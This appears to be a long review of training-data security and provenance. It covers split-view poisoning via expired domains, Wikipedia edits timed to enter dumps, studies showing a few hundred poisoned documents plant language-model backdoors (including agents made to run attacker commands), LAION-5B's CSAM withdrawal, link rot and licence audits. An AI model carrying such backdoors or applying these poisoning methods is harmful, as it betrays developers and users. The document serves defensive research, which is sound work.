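The researchers tested all twenty attacks in a single training run to save money, so another run could give different results. Each attack used a thousand copies of one picture. A developer who removes duplicates before training would delete nearly all of them, so an attacker would have to make each copy slightly different. Many developers may not remove duplicates, though, given how many LAION-5B contains.

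### Exact hashes and what they cost

The curator can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a SHA-256 hash of each picture along with its address. If an attacker later replaces a picture of an apple pie with one of a stop sign, the new picture's hash won't match the published one, and the downloader can discard it.

Reviewers at the security conference that accepted the paper objected that the attack works only on datasets published without hashes, a standard protection. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked hashes, and that three more had come out without them since they first posted the paper.

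Publishers have a reason to hesitate about exact hash checks, because websites often change their pictures. Shrinking a picture, cropping it, saving it in a new format or replacing it with a sharper version all change the hash. *Pew Research on Link Rot* (2024) uses "content drift" for an address that returns something new and "link rot" for one that no longer works. With an exact hash check, the downloader loses the picture in both cases.

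The researchers could measure the loss for CC3M because they had the original files from 2018. Of its 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. Rejecting every image whose hash had changed would have discarded 62% of the images still online. Almost all of the discarded images were presumably harmless, since the search for attacks on CC3M had found only the reseller's advertisements.

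Nobody had kept LAION-400M's original files, so the researchers compared CLIP's numerical summaries of the pictures instead. By this measure, 183 million images, about 45% of the list, changed between the release in November 2021 and August 2022. This count is less reliable than the one for CC3M. It had reached 175 million by April 2022 and hardly grew after that, so some of the differences may have come from how the two groups processed the pictures. The count could also miss pictures saved again in another format, because their hashes might change while their CLIP summaries stayed almost the same. Either way, an exact check against the original files would have rejected a great many harmless pictures.

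Because the original images are missing, a hash that the publisher computes after a list's release protects only against changes made after the hash was computed. If an attacker had already bought the bakery's domain and replaced the apple pie with a stop sign, the publisher would have computed the hash from the stop sign, and the check would then reject the apple pie.

Exact hashes also don't protect against harmful content that was already there when the curator first visited. An attacker may not need to own the site. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies text that outsiders add through public comment sections, and the second attack in Carlini and colleagues' paper uses timed edits to Wikipedia.

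LAION made its hashes optional because, according to Carlini and colleagues, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". That preference is reasonable for a research model that nobody will rely on, but harder to defend for a safety filter in a widely used product.

### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash is a short value computed from how a picture looks, so a resized or re-encoded copy gets the same or a similar value. COYO-700M includes one for each picture. A downloader who accepted near matches could keep many of the pictures that an exact check would reject.

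An attacker can get past this check by adjusting a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the one in the list. Carlini and colleagues conclude from other researchers' attacks on perceptual hashes that these hashes "would not meaningfully prevent" the poisoning attacks. They didn't test this on a dataset, and they call for more research on tolerant checks of this kind. In the apple example, the attacker would need a thousand versions of the picture, each matching a different original, and the model would still have to learn the false label from them. That is much more work than serving one file from every address, though software could do most of it.

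*Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) tested three well-known perceptual hashes against evasion, in which an attacker changes a picture slightly so that its hash no longer matches. Attackers could evade PhotoDNA in up to 100% of tests, but PDQ and NeuralHash resisted evasion well when the attackers had a limited number of tries and couldn't visibly ruin the picture. PDQ's good result is only weak evidence that it would protect a dataset, because evasion helps someone get a forbidden picture past a blocklist, while a poisoner needs a different picture whose hash still matches.

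A downloader could combine several checks by adding exact matches straight to the dataset and, for near matches, looking up when somebody last registered the domain. If that was after the list came out, the downloader would drop the picture. This would stop most buyers of expired domains, but not someone who hacked a working website. It would also wrongly remove pictures from a few sites whose owners forgot to renew, like the two in CC3M.

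Another option is to look for poison in the pictures and captions themselves, without using hashes. *TraceGuard* (2026) does this, but warns that its filter can discard legitimate examples and may remove more from some sources than from others. It also reports that some weaknesses remain when attackers adapt to the filter.

### Which lists and tools check

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem. Maintainers then added SHA-256 hashes to six of the lists: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. FaceScrub and PubFig already had hashes but no official download program, and few people seem to have used the hashes. The researchers examined the six most popular download scripts for each of these two datasets and found only one per dataset that could check the hashes.

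A column called "hash" may not protect the pictures. In LAION's list of translated captions, it holds a hash of the address and the caption text, which stays the same whatever picture the website serves. An early version of LAION-5B had the same kind of hash.

Most people download the images on these lists with img2dataset, a free program that accounted for about three quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains. Carlini and colleagues added an option to check the images' SHA-256 hashes. In version 1.47.0, the check is still off by default, according to PyPI's *img2dataset*. The documentation describes it as a way to be "extra safe" and warns that some of the rejected images are still good. A smaller downloader, *cautious-robot*, can also compare files with published hashes if the user names the column that contains them.

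By default, img2dataset computes a SHA-256 hash of each picture as it arrives and saves it with the caption. A user who forgot to turn on the check can still compare the saved hashes with the published ones and remove the mismatches before training. Two teams can also compare their saved hashes to see how much their copies differ. But the program normally resizes each picture before storing it, so nobody can recompute the original hash from the stored file. Users who want to repeat the check later need to keep the original files too.

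### Address lists in 2025 and 2026

LAION's older lists are now mostly of historical interest. The organisation withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 because it contained links to illegal material, and in August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion entries. *Open by default*, LAION's 2026 project list, directs users to this version. One part of Re-LAION-5B had 1,781 downloads in a month in spring 2026, according to LAION's Hugging Face page. These were downloads of the list, so the number of people who then fetched the pictures is unknown.

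LAION computed the hashes for Re-LAION-5B in March 2023, in response to Carlini and colleagues' study. LAION (2024) says that the hashes keep previously unknown images out of the dataset, but this is true only for users who turn the check on. LAION had also assembled the list in the summer of 2022, so an attacker could have replaced a picture in the months before hashing, and the replacement would have received a valid hash.

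*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that DataComp's largest collection, CommonPool, also includes a hash for each image in its table of 12.8 billion entries. At least one later dataset based on DataComp, which the user Hennara uploaded to Hugging Face, has a SHA-256 column beside the addresses.

Newer datasets often replace only the captions, because the original alt text tends to be short and vague. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides model-written captions for about 490 million images, along with hashes of the captions and keys that point to rows in the original lists. Users who want to check the pictures have to rely on whatever hashes the original lists provide. If a website changed its picture after the original curator computed the hash but before Oh and colleagues downloaded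 it, the picture that the new caption describes would not match the old hash.

Oh and colleagues' download log gives a more recent measure of how these lists decay. By 3 April 2026, they had tried 372 million of DataComp's addresses, and 76.1% returned a file. Another 2.9%, almost 11 million addresses, failed with an unknown-domain error. That is about four times the share of LAION-400M on expired domains in 2022, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. A busy downloader can get this error from a temporary fault, while Carlini and colleagues required four failed lookups over several months. Oh and colleagues also didn't check how many of the domains were for sale, but if even a tenth of the 11 million addresses were on such domains, that would be more than a million pictures.

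Many researchers who use address lists today check only that a picture is there. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sampled 10,000 entries from Re-LAION and checked with each server that the file was available, because many addresses no longer worked. *Theia* (2026) rebuilt part of Incidents1M, a collection of disaster photographs. Its downloader rejected incomplete files and error pages served as images, and replaced each failed address with another from the list until it had 100,000 pictures. These checks work well against link rot, but an attacker's server would pass them by sending a complete, valid picture.

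## Wikipedia dumps: edits timed to enter a snapshot

In frontrunning poisoning, the second attack that Carlini and colleagues studied, the attacker edits a Wikipedia page just before it is copied into a snapshot. The timing matters because editors and bots often revert vandalism within minutes, whereas someone who buys an expired domain can serve a false picture for as long as they pay for the name. Developers train on snapshots rather than the live site, so bad text copied before the revert stays in the snapshot.

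### How Wikimedia copied the English Wikipedia

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, forbids crawlers from copying the live site and offers regular snapshots, called dumps, instead. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words in the training data of BERT, an influential language model from 2018, and 1.5% of the Pile, a later collection of training text from many sources.

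When Carlini and colleagues studied the process in 2022, a new English dump began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. The software sorted the articles by ID number and divided the list among several workers, which ran in parallel, each copying its own articles in order.

A dump therefore didn't show Wikipedia at a single moment. Suppose one worker copied the article on otters at 9:00 a.m. and another copied the article on violins at 6:00 p.m. The dump would have missed a correction made to the otter article at 10:00 a.m. but included a false sentence added to the violin article at 5:50 p.m.

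### How closely an outsider could guess the time

Wikimedia published the progress of each dump as it ran, and the workers kept almost the same pace every time. An outsider could therefore use the previous dump to estimate when a worker would reach a particular article in the next one.

The estimate had two sources of error. Dumps don't record when a worker copied each article, so Carlini and colleagues had to infer the time, and their inference could be off by up to 27 minutes on average. Using those times to predict the next dump added an error of roughly 30 minutes or less in most cases. They concluded that an attacker could, on average, place an edit within an hour of when the article is copied.

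An hour helps an attacker only if bad edits last that long. The researchers searched all edits from January 2021 to June 2022 for the comments that people and bots typically leave when they revert something, and measured how long the edit before each revert had stood. About 32% of reverts took more than an hour. The true delays are probably longer, because a revert sometimes removes an edit older than the latest one. The method also misses bad edits that nobody noticed.

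From these results, the researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the articles in an English dump. This figure is the average chance, over all articles, that one well-timed bad edit would still be there when the worker arrived, so an attacker would have to edit every article to poison that share of the encyclopedia. The calculation assumes Wikimedia would allow this, although Wikimedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive addresses. The researchers also picked the best timing with hindsight.

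The estimate is cautious in other ways. When the time of copying was uncertain, the researchers counted any edit that might have been too late as too late, and they assumed that editors had until the latest possible copying time to revert it. They also assumed that the attacker would try each article only once. They made no edits to Wikipedia because they considered that unethical, so they did not test the figure directly.

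The same calculation gave higher figures for 22 of 35 other languages, and the results across all 35 ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between dumps, which makes the timing easier to predict. Multilingual models also tend to depend more on Wikipedia; the multilingual version of BERT, for example, was trained only on Wikipedia text.

### Random order and delay

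Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. In the first, Wikimedia would copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker couldn't know when it would reach a given page. Reverts on English Wikipedia took 2.5 hours on average. A bad edit that lasted that long would be live for only about a tenth of a 24-hour run, so the snapshot would miss it about nine times out of ten.

Copying pages in random order makes the dump of a large wiki only slightly less fresh, because the copying takes most of a day anyway. On a small wiki, Wikimedia would have to stretch a short job over many hours to get the same protection, and the finished dump would mix pages from more widely separated times. Engineers would also have to rework software that goes through the articles in sequence. The protection weakens if the attacker has many accounts and restores the bad text each time someone removes it.

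In the second defence, Wikimedia would copy an article, hold the copy for a while, and apply any reverts by trusted editors before releasing it. Editors and bots make about half of all reverts within five minutes and 90% within a day. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would therefore cut the share of bad edits that get through from about 50% to 10%. Wikimedia would have to ignore changes from everyone else during the wait, or an attacker could delete good text from the copy.

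Users would then get text that is a day older, which hardly matters for training a model. The effort is a bigger obstacle, because somebody has to decide which editors to trust on each wiki, and the software has to merge their reverts into copies it has already made. Neither defence helps much when few people watch an article, or when a false statement looks reasonable to the people watching it.

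### What Wikimedia changed

Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the vulnerability before Carlini and colleagues published it. The foundation has since rebuilt its dump system, apparently for other reasons. Its engineers discuss their work on a public site called Phabricator, and Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* gives the aims as guaranteed service levels and an end to the old XML export. (XML is a text format that labels each part of a page.)

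The new system's export software writes its files from large internal tables that receive changes to pages, instead of having workers go through the articles on the wiki. One table holds the current version of every page on every Wikimedia wiki and is updated daily, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*. Another holds the full history. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Update MediaWiki Content History SLO draft for SRE review* reports an August 2025 check of the history table, which found that more than 99.6% of a day's 1.4 million new revisions had arrived correctly within 24 hours.

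In January 2026 Wikimedia decided to publish the new exports, mark the old XML dumps as deprecated and stop making mid-month dumps, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). It hadn't announced the end of the mid-month dumps beforehand, and one user complained that this broke existing workflows. The new system also had no equivalent of the "pages-articles" file. That file is a natural choice for training because it contains the current articles and templates but leaves out discussion pages. An engineer replied that there was no plan to remove it from the old system, so anyone who chose it could still be using a dump made by the older process.

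The January decision doesn't mention random order or a delay to allow for reverts. The new exports no longer depend on a worker's progress through a numbered list, but a bad edit can still enter a dump if it is the current version when the system reads the page. If all pages share one cut-off, the new design could make timing easier, because an attacker wouldn't need a separate estimate for each article. The monthly schedule gives an attacker fewer dumps to target, but each one remains the latest for longer.

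Wikimedia also sells a service, Wikimedia Enterprise, for heavy users of its data. In April 2026 the service added a "revert risk" rating to its responses for Wikidata, the foundation's database of facts. Customers could use such ratings to hold back doubtful edits without waiting for a person to revert them, although a rating can flag a good edit or miss a bad one.

### How few documents may matter

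An attacker may need far less than 6.5% of Wikipedia. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this by training 72 language models from scratch. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.

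The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and trained three models for each combination of these settings. The documents paired a trigger phrase with gibberish, so a successfully poisoned model would produce nonsense after the phrase and write normally otherwise.

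The researchers measured the nonsense by its perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably damaged. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. In this experiment the percentage hardly mattered. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's, and the attack worked on both. Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning, a later and smaller stage of training, and found that increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

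At a success rate of 6.5% per edit, an attacker would need nearly 4,000 edits, all close to the time of copying, to get 250 poisoned articles into a dump. Rate limits and blocks would probably stop a careless attacker long before that. By comparison, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates that only 0.13% of web pages would carry an outsider's comment into a training set, so 250 documents would take roughly 190,000 attempts. However, that estimate includes the filters developers use to remove poor text, while the Wikipedia figure only covers getting into the dump.

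Wikipedia's share of training data is uncertain. Souly and colleagues equate 6.5% of Wikipedia with about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training collection, which would make Wikipedia about 4% of Dolma. *Computational Propaganda* puts Wikipedia at 0.067% of the documents in a later version, Dolma 3. The two figures use different versions and may count different things, but by the second, 6.5% of Wikipedia would be only about 0.004% of the documents. If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share, this dilution gives little protection.

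### Whether the result extends to worse behaviour

Gibberish is easy to teach a model and does limited harm. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without training the models further. They didn't test models larger than 13 billion parameters, or whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

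Anthropic argued that publishing the result would help defenders more than attackers, because attackers were already limited mainly by access to the training data, not by how many documents they could write. That is a fair point about the web in general, but timed edits to Wikipedia are worrying because they could provide that access.

Later tests suggest that more harmful behaviour requires more poisoned text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into command-line agents. The backdoor, which made the agent run an attacker's command, survived the clean training. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the largest agent obeyed one kind of trigger at least once in 32 tries in most tests. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a trigger that had worked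 less well, it obeyed in 1.4% of tests, in a single training run. This effect was much weaker than in the gibberish experiment, which used a tenth as many poisoned documents.

The poisoned agents did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a developer wouldn't find the backdoor by measuring general ability. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that damage to a model's general ability grows with the share of poisoned text. A few hundred documents in a huge collection can therefore teach a model one specific behaviour without making it noticeably worse overall.

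The evidence conflicts on how model size affects whether poisoning lasts. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept the backdoor better. *Computational Propaganda* tested a milder attack, meant to make a model favour one company over its rival, and found that clean fine-tuning removed more of the bias in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the bias and the largest ones less than 15%. Both studies used models far smaller than the leading commercial models, so neither gives a reliable estimate for those.

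### A frozen copy keeps its mistakes

A dump makes a training run repeatable, but each repeat also includes anything that was wrong with the text when Wikimedia made the copy, so getting the same result twice is not evidence that the text was sound.

The new exports have dated folders and a list of SHA-256 hashes, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export*. A matching hash can't reveal vandalism that was already in the dump. Dumps also preserve ordinary faults. In February 2026, Wikimedia Phabricator's *MediaWiki content history dataset issues* listed duplicate page titles and inconsistent formatting in the data behind the exports, and warned that such problems reduce trust in the data.

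Recording a dump's date may not be enough to find it again. *Wikipedia XML revision history data dumps* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) reports that Wikimedia deleted dumps after about six months. Geiger and Halfaker put copies of one dump in a public archive so that others could repeat research based on it. A developer who wants to rerun a training job years later should also archive the dump publicly, or at least keep a private copy with its hash.

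A developer can also apply the delay defence without Wikimedia's help. Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit, so the developer can wait a few days after downloading a dump and check whether editors have since reverted any of the copied versions. Replacing those pages creates a new dataset with a new hash. The developer should also keep the original, because investigating any model already trained on it requires that exact text.

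## The withdrawal and re-release of LAION-5B

In December 2023, a researcher at Stanford University reported that LAION-5B, a list of links to images, included links to child sexual abuse material. LAION withdrew the list and, eight months later, published a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B. The illegal material had to be removed, but removing it also ended any realistic chance of rebuilding the exact data used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion, which makes research on those models harder to repeat.

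### Why the filters missed the material

In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) presented 5.85 billion image addresses with captions so that researchers outside a few large companies could study models trained on such data. They recommended the list only for academic research. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, developers also used parts of it to train image generators, including Midjourney and Google's Imagen.

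Each entry in LAION-5B gave the picture's URL, caption and size, a score for how well the caption matched the picture, and estimates of whether the picture was sexual or had a watermark. It did not name the web page where the picture had appeared. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) points out that the original source of a LAION picture is often unknown.

A fuller record of where the images came from might not have helped much. The illegal pictures came from many kinds of site, including mainstream social media, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. When LAION later checked its list against web addresses known to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that tracks such material, it found one match. An address identifies the site that served a file, but a respectable site can serve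 an illegal picture without its operators' knowledge.

LAION had tried to filter out illegal content before the release by using CLIP to look for pictures that resembled certain forbidden descriptions. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, criticised the wording of these descriptions in an interview in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023). "Underaged", for example, is a legal concept that a model trained on ordinary captions has had little chance to learn, and people who post such pictures are unlikely to use the word.

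A second classifier, which looked for sexual content in general, worked better, giving high scores to most of the illegal pictures that Thiel found. Those pictures stayed in the list mainly because LAION's policy was to label sexual pictures and keep them, so that researchers could study them and users could decide what to exclude. The developers of the first Stable Diffusion models trained on a broad selection that included the labelled pictures.

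Thiel argues that LAION could have removed every known abuse image by working with child-protection organisations, which keep hashes of the pictures they have identified. LAION now advises other dataset makers to work with these organisations. Hash matching can't find a picture that nobody has reported yet, so a classifier is still useful as a second check.

### How many links there were

Thiel's team began work in September 2023. Researchers may not go looking for abuse images, so the team sent addresses from the list to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches a picture and compares its perceptual hash with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) then examined the matches, and the Stanford researchers never viewed the pictures. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, also describes using exact hashes,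 classifiers and searches for related entries. ("CSAM" stands for child sexual abuse material.)

The team flagged 3,226 entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media. About 30% of the addresses the team checked no longer worked, so some illegal pictures had probably disappeared before anyone could test them. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times what the team found.

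LAION took its datasets down on 19 December, the day before Stanford published the report. LAION says it first heard of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist and complains that Stanford had known about the links for weeks or months. The complaint is reasonable, since security researchers normally warn a maintainer before they go public, and with an earlier warning LAION could have withdrawn the list sooner.

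### Cleaning a list without opening its links

In 2024 LAION used its image hashes, which it had computed to guard against swapped images, to find entries for known abuse images. IWF and C3P supplied about 16.2 million hashes of known abuse images and addresses, and Thiel supplied another 3,114. LAION compared these with its own hashes and deleted the matching entries, without having to open any links or hold any images. The method requires someone to have downloaded each image once to compute its hash.

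LAION reports 1,129 matches from C3P's hashes, 18 from IWF's and 1,714 from Thiel's. These add up to 2,861, but LAION gives the total as 2,236, presumably because some entries matched more than one list. The 2,236 entries are about one in every 2.6 million and include all 1,008 confirmed links.

LAION calls this number an upper bound on the links to abuse material known to its partners, since many of the links were probably dead by then. That claim is too strong, because exact hashes miss resized or re-saved copies and only 1,714 of Thiel's 3,114 hashes matched anything. LAION doesn't explain the other 1,400. The count may be too high as a measure of what was still online in 2024 and too low as a measure of what LAION-5B had originally linked to.

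LAION also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported as leading to pictures that could reveal children's private information. It could confirm only some of these reports but deleted every matching link to be safe.

LAION then made much larger cuts to produce two versions of Re-LAION-5B. For the "research" version, it removed about 65 million entries that had both a high score for sexual content and suspicious words in the caption. For "research-safe", it removed about 176 million, including most of the sexual pictures. LAION gives the size of the new dataset as 5,526,641,167 entries, roughly 320 million fewer than the original 5.85 billion. Neither cut is large enough to account for the difference, and LAION doesn't explain it in the announcement. Anyone tracing how the new list was made from the old one would need that explanation.

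### Why LAION couldn't say exactly what it removed

Software projects normally publish a list of changes with each new version. Thiel began his project expecting to find and delete the bad links, then realised that the version history would contain a list of links to abuse images. Publishing hashes of the links wouldn't solve this, because many people still had the old dataset and could hash its links to see which ones matched.

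Even without a list of changes, anyone with both versions can compare them. If LAION had removed only the 2,236 suspected links, the comparison would have revealed all of them. It removed at least 65 million entries, so the suspected links are hidden among about 29,000 times as many others. This protects the people in the pictures better than a precise correction would, but it also changes the dataset far more.

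LAION suggested using the same comparison to clean old copies. A laboratory that holds all or part of LAION-5B looks up each of its entries in Re-LAION-5B and deletes the ones that aren't there, along with any pictures it downloaded for them. It doesn't have to download the whole collection again or learn which entries were illegal. This works for a derived dataset only if its maker kept the original addresses or some other identifier for the old entries. A collection of pictures with new captions and no addresses would be much harder to clean.

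Nobody can make every holder of the old list delete or clean it. LAION asked users to do so, and eight months later it was still urging laboratories to move to the new list. Fortune (2023) reported that Stanford similarly advised people with training sets based on LAION-5B to delete them or have an intermediary clean them.

Cleaning the data doesn't change models already trained on it. Thiel estimated that people had built thousands of models on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the Stanford report recommended that platforms stop distributing any that lacked safeguards, where feasible. Runway, one of the companies behind Stable Diffusion, later removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

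These removals also make safety research harder. Thiel told Hendrix that some researchers still needed to study how the illegal material had affected Stable Diffusion 1.5. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without that material and compare the two versions, but the comparison is fair only if the rest of the training data stays the same. LAION's cleaned list doesn't meet that condition because it also lacks millions of other entries.

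For most datasets, such as one withdrawn over a licence dispute, a trusted archive could keep the withdrawn version and let approved researchers use it. But few organisations may lawfully hold abuse images, and every extra copy adds to the harm. In this case removal should take priority, even though it makes some experiments impossible to repeat.

### How much of a list still downloads

Even without the withdrawal, link rot would have prevented anyone from downloading all the same LAION-5B images again. A team that downloaded LAION-400M in September 2022, the year after its release, got 90.7% of the images, according to *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025). *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) found that about 10% of LAION-5B's links were dead. Thiel's figure of 30% later that year is probably not typical, because his team concentrated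 on sexual images, which websites may be more likely to remove.

The larger recent measurements use DataComp, which draws on the same web archive as LAION-5B and overlaps heavily with it. *LEMoN* (2024) reports downloading 9.96 million of 12.8 million pictures (78%) in November 2024. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports 77% for a sample ten times larger. In the crawl by Oh and colleagues, which had retrieved 76.1% by April 2026, servers refused access to 6.5% of the addresses, and the file was missing at another 6.4%. A refused picture may still be online for ordinary visitors, so another team with different software might be able to download it.

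After Oh and colleagues rejected small pictures and unusable files, 39.6% of the addresses remained. Most of that further loss came from the size limit, not link rot. Two teams could start with the same list on the same day and train on very different datasets if they chose different size limits.

Lists of documents can decay faster than lists of single images, because one missing picture makes a whole document incomplete. According to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025), only half of the 141 million documents in OBELICS, a collection of web documents with several pictures each, were still complete in June 2024.

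Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026), in *RefinedGAW*, followed LAION's example and released addresses and descriptions for 122 million documents from German university websites, but not the text, because European law is unclear about redistributing such collections. On 3 August 2026 they tried to download a sample and recovered 36% of the web pages and 40% of the PDFs. Older pages were much harder to recover. Only 19% of the web pages collected in February 2013 could still be downloaded, compared with 75% of those collected in June 2025, little more than a year earlier.

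Even when a download succeeded, the text was often different. Idahl and colleagues could exactly reproduce only 5% of the web pages and 8% of the PDF texts. Web pages had often changed, but more than half of the downloaded PDFs were identical to the archived files. Only 36% of those PDFs produced the same text again, because the text-recognition software can give different results on different runs. Researchers who want to repeat an experiment should therefore save the extracted text as well as the original file.

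### Comparing models trained years apart

Missing pictures can change a model's score by as much as a new method does. DFN, a method for choosing good training pictures, had a published average score of 0.373 using all 128 million pictures in a DataComp collection. *Filter Like You Test* (2025) repeated the experiment with the 119 million it could download and got 0.364. That drop of 0.009 is larger than the published gain from adding another method, HYPE, to DFN, which raised the score by 0.006 to 0.379. Chance differences between training runs might explain some of the drop, but *Filter Like You Test* attributes its differences from published scores mainly to the missing pictures.

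The same problem can make a better method look worse to someone who compares only published scores. LEMoN, which finds wrongly labelled pictures, beat a simpler filter on average when both used the 9.96 million pictures available in 2024. Neither matched the scores in the original DataComp paper, which had more pictures available.

The surviving pictures may also differ from the lost ones. Idahl and colleagues warn that the documents they could recover came disproportionately from recent crawls and long-lasting URLs. If image links fail in the same pattern, a model trained in 2026 will be trained on relatively fewer pictures from small sites that have closed, and adding random pictures to restore the original number won't correct this.

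Researchers can avoid much of the problem by training the old and new methods on the same downloaded copy. This takes more work than quoting an old score, but then the same pictures are missing from both methods' training data. They can also publish the identifiers of the entries they downloaded, so a later team can see how much its copy differs.

A dataset's maintainer can prevent link rot by storing the pictures. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) does this with pictures believed to be free of copyright. If a picture has to be removed, the maintainer replaces it with a similar one from a reserve of about 25 million. The dataset keeps its size and general character, so new models remain roughly comparable with old ones, although nobody can exactly repeat an earlier training run. LAION couldn't easily copy this approach because many of its pictures are under copyright.

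### What a notice of withdrawal should record

Someone who finds an old copy of a withdrawn dataset needs to know whether the copy is affected and what to do with it. The table shows how much of this information LAION gave in its first notice (LAION, 2023) and in its announcement of the new list.

| | December 2023 notice | August 2024 announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Press reports of possible abuse material | 2,236 matches with suspected abuse material |
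| Date | 19 December 2023 | 30 August 2024 |
| Affected versions | "The LAION datasets" | LAION-5B and datasets derived from it |
| Successor | None, but LAION called the withdrawal temporary | Two versions of Re-LAION-5B |
| Advice to users | States that the law requires immediate deletion of abuse material | Move to the new list or clean old copies against it |

The first notice was adequate for an emergency, when speed mattered more than detail. Its main weakness was omitting the affected versions. LAION could have included the SHA-256 hash of each withdrawn file of web addresses. A laboratory could then have checked whether it still had any of those files. Publishing the hashes would not have revealed which addresses led to illegal material, because each hash covers a whole file with millions of addresses.

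LAION posted both notices on its website, so a user who didn't follow the news could have missed them. People now have to give their affiliation before downloading Re-LAION-5B from Hugging Face. LAION could use those records to contact users directly if it has to withdraw the new list.

A hub can provide much less information about a withdrawal than LAION did. When an owner deletes a dataset on Hugging Face, its page and version history disappear. A program that requests the dataset gets a not-found error, much as it would for a misspelled name or a private dataset. The error doesn't include a reason, date or successor. A person might search for an explanation, but an AI agent might look for another copy, which could be the version that the owner withdrew.

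Deleting only the harmful file isn't enough either, because anyone could retrieve it from the previous commit. The owner has to erase the commit history and then leave a notice at the old address. Hubs could make this the normal procedure by asking for a reason and a replacement when an owner deletes a dataset, and by including both in the error message that programs receive.

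## Croissant and the rules on recording where data came from

A notice of withdrawal helps only people who know which datasets they used and where those datasets came from. In 2023 that information was often hard to find. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced 1,858 text datasets back to their authors and found that their hosting sites gave no licence for about 70% of them.

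### Missing and wrong licences

The datasets came from 44 popular collections that developers use to fine-tune language models. One of these, the Flan Collection, combines 450 datasets, so a developer who downloads it may have to follow many authors' terms.

For each dataset, the auditors, who included legal experts, gathered every licence they could find on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code (a site that linked research papers to code and data), and in the dataset's own paper. They accepted a licence only if the dataset's authors had applied it to the data, not just to the accompanying code. They sorted the licences by whether they allowed commercial use, required credit, or required anything derived from the data to carry the same terms. If a dataset had several licences, they counted the strictest.

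| Site | No licence given | Same category as the audit | Too permissive | Labelled commercial but restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% | 58 datasets |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% | 122 datasets |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% | 7 datasets |

The "too permissive" column includes cases where a site left out a licence that restricted use, and these omissions are most of the column's errors for GitHub and Papers with Code. The last column counts a more serious mistake, where the site offered a dataset for commercial use but the audit found that its terms allowed only non-commercial or academic use. Hugging Face's labels had this error for 122 of the 432 datasets with such terms. Mahari and colleagues think contributors often mistook the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data.

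Whether some of these count as errors depends on a legal judgment. OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to build competing models, and the audit treated data generated by those models as non-commercial. Lawyers dispute whether the terms bind someone who downloads the data from a third party.

Even after this work, the auditors could find no licence for 30% of the datasets. A developer can't tell whether the author of such a dataset forgot to add one or meant to set no conditions, so cautious companies avoid data that they might be free to use.

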